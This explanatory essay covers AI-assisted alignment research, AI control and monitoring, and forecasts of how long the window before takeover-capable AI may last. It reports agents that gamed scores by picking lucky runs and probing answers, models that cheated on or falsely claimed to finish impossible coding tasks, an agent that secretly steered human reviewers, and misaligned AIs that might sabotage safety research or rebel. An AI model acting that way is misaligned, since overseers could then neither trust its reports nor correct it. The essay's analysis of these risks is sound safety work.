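In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes AI progress and AI safety as two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI helps people build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already run safely to get better at managing the risks, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve further. The aim is for the safety loop to stay ahead of the capabilities loop, or to give people the means to slow that loop down.

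The safety loop includes more than alignment research. AI could also help people measure how dangerous a new model is, or help competitors agree to hold back by finding deals that suit both sides. Such an agreement adds calendar time, whereas AI adds effective research time when it does alignment research itself. Holding back also limits the safety loop, because alignment researchers then have to make do with the AI they already have.

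Carlsmith worries most about a case in which AI does most of the capability research while alignment research still depends on people. This could happen because AI becomes good at AI R&D long before safety work, or because companies assign too little of their AI labour to safety. If alignment is also fairly hard and nobody greatly restrains AI development, people will probably soon have AI that they can't control.

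### The sweet spot

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the range of capability in which AI can radically improve people's ability to manage the risks but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The corresponding research window starts with the first AI that can help this much and ends with the first AI capable of taking over. The window exists only if AI becomes that helpful before it becomes able to take over, and it might become able to take over first.

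Even a wide sweet spot may not last long. Suppose getting from helpful AI to takeover-capable AI would take one year at today's pace of progress. If capability research runs ten times faster, developers will cross the sweet spot in about five weeks. Stronger cybersecurity and other countermeasures postpone its end, but the faster AI progresses, the less calendar time they add.

To use the sweet spot, people also have to recognise that they are in it, get the AIs to do safety work to the best of their ability, and devote enough computing power to that work. They may have to slow AI development to stay in it long enough.

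Different tasks may have different sweet spots. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help with coordination at a lower level of capability than it needs for alignment research. Suppose that, on an invented scale, AI can help negotiate and verify an agreement at level 60, do alignment research at level 90, and take over at level 100. If AI gains ten levels per month, people have four months of its help with the agreement before it can take over, but only one month of its help with alignment. If alignment research needs level 105 instead, it has no sweet spot, but people could still use the four months of help with the agreement to gain more time.

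Developers may have different sweet spots too. A commenter on the essay pointed out that developers differ in how capable an AI they can safely deploy, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A company with strong security may be safe with an AI that could escape from a careless competitor. The company can then use its sweet spot to judge how long it can safely use its own AI, but not when the competitor's AI will become dangerous.

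AI can still do safety research after the sweet spot ends. Carlsmith calls the next stage the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them not wanting to. The danger grows as takeover becomes easier and requires fewer AIs. He expects people to enter this zone eventually if they build superintelligent agents, because he doubts that countermeasures alone can contain such agents. People therefore need to make enough progress on the AIs' motives before the sweet spot ends.

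### Could an AI solve alignment without being able to rebel?

Critics doubt that alignment research has a sweet spot. Their argument has four steps:

1. To solve alignment, an AI would have to outperform the best human experts at AI research and at reasoning about what minds want.
2. An AI with these abilities, running as many fast copies, could probably take over or build a successor that could.
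3. Its work would consist of studying the motives of AIs, so it would notice if its own goals differed from what people want.
4. If they did differ, it would have a reason to sabotage the research or rebel.

People would therefore have to solve alignment before they could trust an AI to solve it. The critics add that if there is a narrow gap between AI being able to solve alignment and being able to rebel, competing companies will rush through it.

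Greenblatt accepts much of this. If people put AIs in charge of all safety research, he thinks it is almost true by definition that those AIs could seize power if they were misaligned. But he distinguishes full automation from substantial help. People can monitor weaker AIs and restrict their actions, and may get a lot of useful work from them even if they are misaligned and know it. People would use this work to align AIs that are only just capable enough to replace human safety researchers. He expects that to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and would like people to gain a few extra calendar years for it if they can.

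Greenblatt also asks for less from these AIs than the critics do. They must avoid scheming and reliably try to do what people intend, even on open-ended research that nobody can easily check, but they don't have to share all human values. Redwood Research hopes that AIs that meet this standard would make their successors more trustworthy, so small flaws would shrink from one generation to the next. It calls this a "basin of good deference" and admits getting into it could be very hard. It recommends handing over to AIs barely above the minimum capability, partly because less capable AIs are less likely to scheme.

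The main remaining disagreement is whether partial alignment makes capable AI much safer. One critic thinks it barely helps until people have almost solved the whole problem. The critic also thinks that thoroughly aligning even a weak AI would take an understanding so deep that most of it would also apply to superintelligence. If so, Greenblatt's easier first step is nearly as hard as the whole problem.

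The critics' argument is strong against plans in which a controlled AI solves all of alignment, but much weaker against using AI to write code, run experiments and build tests, which current models already do without being able to take over. Very large speed-ups are harder to defend, because they require people to hand over nearly all of the judgement too. In the laboratory's example, the first takeover-capable AI arrives on 1 January 2028, halfway through the six calendar months spent preparing for handoff. If the laboratory uses that AI for the second half of the work, it has already left the sweet spot.

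### The view that people must make progress first

Some researchers conclude that people must make radical progress on alignment before AI can safely contribute much. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that plans to align AI step by step with the help of AI contain an "ordering error". They think such plans assume at some point that somebody has already solved alignment, without explaining how.

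As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that humanity should not attempt to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance their own minds, for instance by uploading them to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter humans that result. This would probably take so long that the world would need a sustained pause in AI development. On this view, alignment research depends on a milestone in human intelligence rather than AI capability, and further AI progress only leaves less time to reach it.

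Carlsmith thinks a long global pause would be so hard to achieve that he would need very strong arguments before relying on it alone. He thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour without seriously trying to use it, though he calls it both the most powerful and the most dangerous tool available. He accepts that the attempt may fail, and wants as much time as possible even if it succeeds. The disagreement is partly about what AI can do, which researchers have begun to test.

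### Research with a score to improve

The clearest successes come from problems where a computer can score every attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers.

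Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five calendar days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. But the agents could invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts, and some of them cheated, for example by picking out lucky runs or by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to find the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

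The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, which suggests the agents had found more than tricks. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods with Anthropic's production training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, but the time needed to adapt a method is part of the time it takes to turn an idea into a working safeguard.

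Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small model for about half an hour on one AI chip. It then checked the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

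The agents' methods worked beyond the particular tests used to develop them. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied a leading method for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose their own methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

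According to the paper, this isn't a direct comparison because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment shows that a cheap automated search can beat untested expert ideas, but not that AI has better research judgement than people. Agents still cost far less, at about $4 per hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

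The agents did about equally well on these problems whether they started from a researcher's idea or chose their own. If this holds more widely, people wouldn't have to direct each project of this kind, which would remove one of the slow human steps.

An early trial by the same team comes closer to what a company would need during a short research window. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by Sonnet 5, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated audit for the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. That is very fast for this result, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, which covers only those ten failures. Nobody tested whether the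 gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Such work may slow down as the failures get harder to observe. Chen and colleagues say their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, an agent could make only about 60 attempts, one after another, in six months. Undiscovered failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

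### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on questions whose answers a computer could not score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses data tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

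The agents managed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Their reading of earlier research impressed the original authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the negative results as important findings.

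More time might not have helped. On the question about personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and it finished with most of its credit unspent. The AI reviewer built into the agents' set-up never recommended accepting a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing direction. The reviewer had already identified many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found, so AI may be better at finding faults in research than at fixing them. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they can't be sure of this, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about two bad papers.

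Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Even so, the verdict on each paper was clear, and repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. The results suggest that the models of mid-2026 greatly speed up running experiments, but that people still have to decide which experiments matter and when to start again. The team plans to test newer models.

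This difference between scored and open-ended work could make the research window less valuable. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. If companies can make models more capable mostly by improving scores, AI will speed up capability research first, and the parts of alignment that need judgement will fall behind.

### Mistakes that look like success

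*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a scenario in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next one is safe. It focuses on mistakes that nobody notices, because a bad paper does limited harm if experts can see that it is bad. It argues, without an experiment, that such mistakes could leave people with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the AIs aren't secretly sabotaging the work.

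Many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically unreliable. One is deciding what a test result implies about an AI's behaviour in situations that are too dangerous to test. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 10%.

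People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Other sciences correct their errors over time, but an error in alignment research might be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous AI.

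The paper considers two remedies. Developers could train AIs on similar tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. They could also divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Neither is ready, because nobody can yet predict well enough what carries over, and some of the smaller judgements would still be hard to make and combine.

There is little evidence so far about how often undetected errors occur. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time, but people caught these cases. The experts in the NeurIPS test also saw the agents' mistakes easily, but they had spent months on the same questions. Nobody will have that advantage when an AI reports a new result in alignment. A company could then believe it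 had gained five effective years of research when much of the work was wrong.

### How human review limits the speed-up

People could try to catch these mistakes by checking every result, but checking is slow and would limit the speed-up. Checking only one result in ten raises that limit tenfold but leaves the other nine unchecked. Wen and colleagues report that checking their agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward AIs only for good scores, because the AIs may then produce methods that people can't follow.

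AI already produces far more work than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents generated text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody had to read it all because a computer could verify the resulting proof, but no existing program can verify that an AI is safe to put in charge of its successors.

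AI companies already leave most monitoring of their internal agents to other AIs. The report by Pistillo and colleagues contains several figures for the share that reaches people. The figures differ because they cover different things.

| Activity counted | Share that reaches human reviewers | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Internal AI agent activity, general figure | Less than 0.01% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
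| OpenAI's internal coding agents | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Anthropic's most-used internal platform | 0.00005% to 0.0001% | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 1 million |

The general figure is an upper limit, so it is consistent with the other two, but it is at least 100 times higher than the estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues inferred the number from its statements that AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts per week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts per week, of which people review about 50. The percentages for both companies are therefore estimates based on company statements, and Anthropic's could change a good deal if either the rounded count of flagged transcripts or the rounded flagging rate is off.

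These figures measure only how often people look for dangerous behaviour by agents. Researchers probably read a much larger share of the results of alignment research carefully. Checking a tiny share for dangerous behaviour can also be enough if the AI monitors pick out the right cases. But the monitors may overlook the same problems as the agents they watch, and Pistillo and colleagues say that no company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. They propose hiding deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many both the monitors and the reviewers miss. Such a test would also help a company decide how much checking it can safely skip when time is short.

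Human review is slow even when the monitors work. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human would have more than five subjective days in that time. A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people still reviewed 50 per week, they would need almost two calendar years to finish, though they could probably work faster in an emergency.

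Reviewers may also approve work without forming their own opinion. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. A company in a hurry may therefore gain little protection from keeping people formally in charge of its safety decisions.

Review delays a task more when more of the task needs human judgement. The laboratory has six calendar months to prepare for handoff, which takes 3.5 effective years, or 42 effective months. Suppose computers can check nine-tenths of the work, which AI does 20 times faster, and people have to do the remaining tenth at their normal pace. The AI's part then takes 1.9 calendar months and the human part takes 4.2, so the laboratory just misses its deadline. Making the AI twice as fast would save about one month, but if the human part were twice as large, the laboratory would be more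 than four months late.

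## How long the interval is expected to be

The imaginary laboratory has six calendar months between full AI R&D automation and its first takeover-capable AI. That figure is invented, but several researchers have tried to forecast how long a comparable stretch of AI progress will take. Their estimates range from under a year to several years. They disagree about how AI research works, and they also choose different start and end points for the interval.

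### The main forecasts

Tom Davidson published one of the first detailed models in 2023, while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In this compute-centric model, AI improves because companies buy more computing power and find better algorithms, and AI gradually takes over the work of finding those algorithms. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could perform all of them.

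In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research group Forethought, started from full automation of AI R&D instead. They modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays the same. They put the chance that it would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20%.

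AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this AI arrives in March 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI then passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65% of the expected pace. At that pace, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

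Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the time between full or nearly full automation of AI R&D and a superintelligence that nobody can control might by default be 12 calendar months. She also mentioned 6 and 18 months as illustrations.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's speed about 17 calendar months after full automation.

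The latest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which revised its views within days of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that the top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They also report a toy model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens.

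| Forecast | Start | End | Clock | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can perform all of them | Calendar time | About 3 years (median) | 2023 |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | Full AI R&D automation | AI has made 3 years of progress at the recent pace | Calendar time | About 60% chance of less than 1 year | 2025 |
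| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | Calendar time | 10 to 12 months (scenario) | 2025 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Full coding automation, late 2027 | Superintelligence, mid-2029 | Calendar time | About 18 months, at 65% of the pace in AI 2027 | February 2026 |
| Cotra, in 80,000 Hours | Full or nearly full AI R&D automation | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Calendar time | 12 months (possible default) | 2026 |
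| Chan and colleagues | Full AI R&D automation | AI progress is 10 times as fast as today | Calendar time | About 17 months | September 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Calendar time | 35–65% chance of less than 14 months | November 2026 |
| Davidson's toy model | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Calendar time | About 1 year, if a software intelligence explosion happens | November 2026 |

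### Why nobody should average them

Davidson's three years, Chan and colleagues' 17 months and Cotra's 12 months are estimates of different intervals, so their average of about 22 months isn't meaningful. Davidson's interval starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, whereas the other two start when AI can do all of AI research. Cotra's ends when AI is too powerful to control, while Chan and colleagues' ends when progress reaches a certain speed, regardless of what AI can do by then.

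The forecasts in the last two rows of the table start from a date instead of a milestone, so they include the time until AI can automate research, which the other forecasts leave out. A forecast of superintelligence in one year could consist of eleven months until full automation and one month after it, or one month until full automation and eleven months after it. Alignment researchers who need the automated AI would have eleven times as long in the second case.

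Some of the estimates also depend on whether a particular event happens, such as a software intelligence explosion. Someone who gives that explosion a 50% chance might expect superintelligence in one year if it happens and in five years if it doesn't. Their average is three years, but they don't expect it to take three years in either case.

The rows aren't independent either. Davidson contributed to four of the eight, including the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on another three. If all three share a mistaken assumption, most of the table is wrong in the same direction.

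### How the feedback loop works

Once AI R&D is fully automated, the length of the interval depends on how quickly each generation of AI can produce the next. The calculation starts with the supply of AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, per day. On a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a researcher an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens could do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The true number could be ten times lower or higher, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AIs will cost no more to run than today's.

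These AIs look for better software, including algorithms, training data and ways of running models more cheaply. If they find it, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has recently fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the ability. If the workforce grew at those rates, it would become a hundred times larger in between eight months and just over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price comes from better chips, so software alone would take somewhat longer.

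Good ideas also get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which grows faster, the research workforce or the difficulty of the remaining problems. Economists summarise this with the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster and each improvement takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

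The remaining factors are the computing power available for experiments, the time needed to train a new model, and the distance to the end point. An author may therefore forecast a short interval because they expect a strong feedback loop or because the end point is close.

### A worked example

Forethought's model has the returns to research effort at its centre, and Chan and colleagues publish a simple model of the same kind. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate

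dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. After full automation, AIs do all the research, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation shows that the growth rate of software quality is proportional to

A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling then multiplies the pace by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 calendar months, roughly how long it takes now. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. All nine take about 17 calendar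 months in total. At that point AI makes a year of today's progress in about five weeks.

The table below repeats the calculation for other values of r by changing only λ. β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 calendar months.

| Returns to research effort, r | Calendar time from full AI R&D automation to nine doublings of software quality | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
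|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 years | 0.3 times |
| 1.0 | 3.4 years | The same |
| 1.2 | 25 months | 3.5 times |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 290 times |

Reducing r from 1.39 to 1.2 adds eight months, and reducing it to 0.8 adds almost five years. Nobody knows r precisely enough to choose between these rows. Ho and Whitfill looked at three subfields of AI and got central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three, the plausible range extends below 1. With the widest range, 0.38 to 2.7, the nine doublings would take anywhere from about six months to more than thirty years.

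The returns to research also determine how much the distance to the end point matters. At r = 1.39, eighteen doublings take only a month and a half longer than nine, because the later ones are so fast, but at r = 1 they take twice as long. The exact capability required for superintelligence therefore matters little if progress accelerates strongly, but could change the estimate by years if progress is steady. The acceleration can't last forever, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

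These durations also assume that progress is no faster on the day of full automation than it is today. But if millions of AI researchers started work at once, the pace would probably jump. Including such a jump in the model, as Forethought does, shortens the whole process. A threefold jump, for example, would cut the 17 months to about six.

### Experiments and training runs

The worked example leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't increase. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that the explosion can't happen at all if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, but researchers can already predict a lot about large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this.

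Historical estimates of r are probably biased upward. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to labour may have depended on the chips. If half of that effect did, λ is 0.70 instead of 1.40, r is about 0.7, and nine doublings take more than nine calendar years instead of 17 months. Other errors bias the estimates downward. For instance, most ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

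Training time could also slow progress. The largest runs can last three months or more, but in the worked example the ninth doubling takes only about 16 days. If each doubling needed a new three-month run, only the first two would be unaffected, and all nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17. AIs could avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly without retraining it, or by making training more efficient so that each run is shorter. Nobody knows how much time either method could save.

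Tasks that AI can't do would slow the loop in a similar way. In a mathematical analysis from July 2026, Davidson and other economists found that automation can produce explosive growth despite such tasks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. But Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow research.

### The case for a longer interval

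The feedback loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing power. Chan and colleagues cite that paper for the conclusion that AI doesn't yet make research productive enough for this, though newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic's faster progress is consistent with this because the company was still adding people and chips. If the loop remains too weak to sustain itself even after full automation, superintelligence could take many years.

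But the conclusion applies to AI that still shares the work with people, so it mainly shows that the explosion hasn't started. It gives little information about how fast an explosion would be once AI does all the research.

Using data on real work, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. This gap affects when the interval starts but not necessarily how long it lasts. For example, if the milestone arrives when AI can do one-month tasks, the deadline arrives when it can do ten-year tasks, and task length doubles every four calendar months, the interval is about 28 months. If the tasks AI can do are really 33 times shorter than the benchmarks suggest, both dates come 20 months later and the interval stays the same length.

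The slower growth that Naam sees in real task lengths would lengthen the window. If task lengths doubled every eight months instead of every four, the window in the example would last about 55 months. His evidence covers only a few months at OpenAI, and the trend could be misleading if researchers give AI more difficult tasks as it improves. Still, there is little other public data on how AI performs in actual AI research, and his evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate directly from benchmarks.

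Naam also mentions an explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress should slow again when spending growth slows. Before accounting for AI's own contribution to research, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected progress to slow, because training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

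Hardware could also make the interval longer. Better software can be used in research immediately, but better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion that ran out of software improvements would have to wait for better chips. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggests that AIs better than top experts at all computer work might need a year or two to control enough robots to run the factories themselves. If superintelligence needs many more chips than companies have, that time has to be added to the interval.

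Present methods might also stall. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Companies can make up for some of the shortfall by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, as they already do in mathematics and coding. This works well for much of AI research but may not in fields such as biology, where each attempt requires slow and expensive experiments. The best models still fail at some research tasks. Chan and colleagues mention debugging problems at OpenAI that GPT-6 can't solve but experienced researchers can in hours or days.

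A stall in AI progress would affect alignment research differently depending on when it happened. If it came before AI could help much with alignment, it would only postpone the milestone. If it came after that point but before the first takeover-capable AI, the interval could last for years. This would be the best outcome for many alignment plans, but nobody can predict whether progress will stall there.

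History gives some general support to people who expect slow change. Cotra explains that economies at the technological frontier have grown by about 2% per year for the last 100 to 150 years, and that electricity, television and computers didn't visibly raise this rate. People who expect fast change point to the much longer record, in which growth sped up greatly from perhaps 0.1% per year in 3000 BC. They think this happened because more people produced more ideas, and better ideas supported more people. AI could restart that loop. Neither record is much help in predicting the months after full AI R&D automation, though, because AI research could speed up tenfold long before the effect showed up in economic statistics.

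### The evidence for a shorter interval

Until recently, the main argument for a short interval was theoretical. Now there is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, seemingly by a considerable amount, while people still direct it. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. By this measure, AI progress is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

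In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had changed its forecast in the other direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had. One main reason was that the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's finding directly contradicts this assumption, so a large revision was reasonable.

They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

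- Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat the uncertainty.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028.
- Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the current acceleration. The date becomes later if the runs must also match the smaller acceleration of May 2026.

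The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they may underestimate the pace of progress. But they rely heavily on Anthropic's data, including opinions and ratings that METR or Anthropic treats with caution, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

These dates are again for the start of the interval, so the group's view of its length has to be inferred from the group's two forecasts. Suppose one member gives an 80% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and a 50% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. If the AI researcher has to come first, top-expert-dominating AI follows by the end of 2027 in 50/80, or about 63%, of the cases in which the AI researcher arrives that year. That member would therefore expect the interval to be less than a year, and perhaps much less.

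thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but suspects that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry about extreme risks, most think these are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

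METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration. According to thezvi, it found no clear ones, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, which could help settle the dispute about compute. Chan and colleagues say a better estimate of r needs data on how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labour. Without such data, outsiders can see that progress is faster but not whether it would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips.

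The evidence of late 2026 is much stronger on when the interval will start than on how long it will be. It makes a short interval more likely, because a feedback loop that is already noticeable with people in charge will probably be stronger without them. But an interval of several years is still compatible with everything METR measured, particularly if experiments need more and more computing power. thezvi sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs the decisive events to come after 2027, or if it needs them to come in 2027.

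### Crunch time

Cotra uses "crunch time" for the period that starts when AI R&D is fully or almost fully automated. At that point AIs may not yet be very dangerous, but progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years could happen in a year or two, or even in six months. Her default of 12 calendar months is an illustration, not the result of a model. In the same interview she also speaks of a window of two or six years.

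She wants companies to use as much AI labour as possible during crunch time to protect people from the next generations of AI, rather than nearly all of it to make AI more capable. Besides doing alignment research, AIs could find and repair weaknesses in computer systems, prepare defences against new diseases and help governments negotiate. She has also considered whether a grantmaker should keep billions of dollars ready to buy computing power for this work when crunch time begins.

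The plan requires a window like Carlsmith's sweet spot to last at least six months to a year without any drastic slowdown. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, people probably wouldn't notice in time. The plan could fail even in a longer window if AIs were brilliant at AI R&D and bad at everything else, because people would know they had six months left but have no AI that could help them. Cotra thinks this problem is partly solvable, since AIs that are good at AI R&D could use that skill to make themselves better at other tasks. She also notes that much safety research closely resembles ordinary AI research.

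Because crunch time may be short, Cotra recommends starting early on work with long lead times, such as stockpiling protective equipment. She thinks 12 months would not be enough to prepare fully, and hopes people will slow AI development at that point.

### Superintelligence is not the task deadline

Most of these forecasts end at superintelligence or something close to it, but few safety tasks are due exactly then. In the laboratory's example, the model weights have to be secure by the time the automated coder arrives. The AI 2027 forecast starts at roughly that point, so a company that only began its security work then would already be late. Other deadlines come during the interval. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general. Defences against AI hackers would then be needed well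 before superintelligence.

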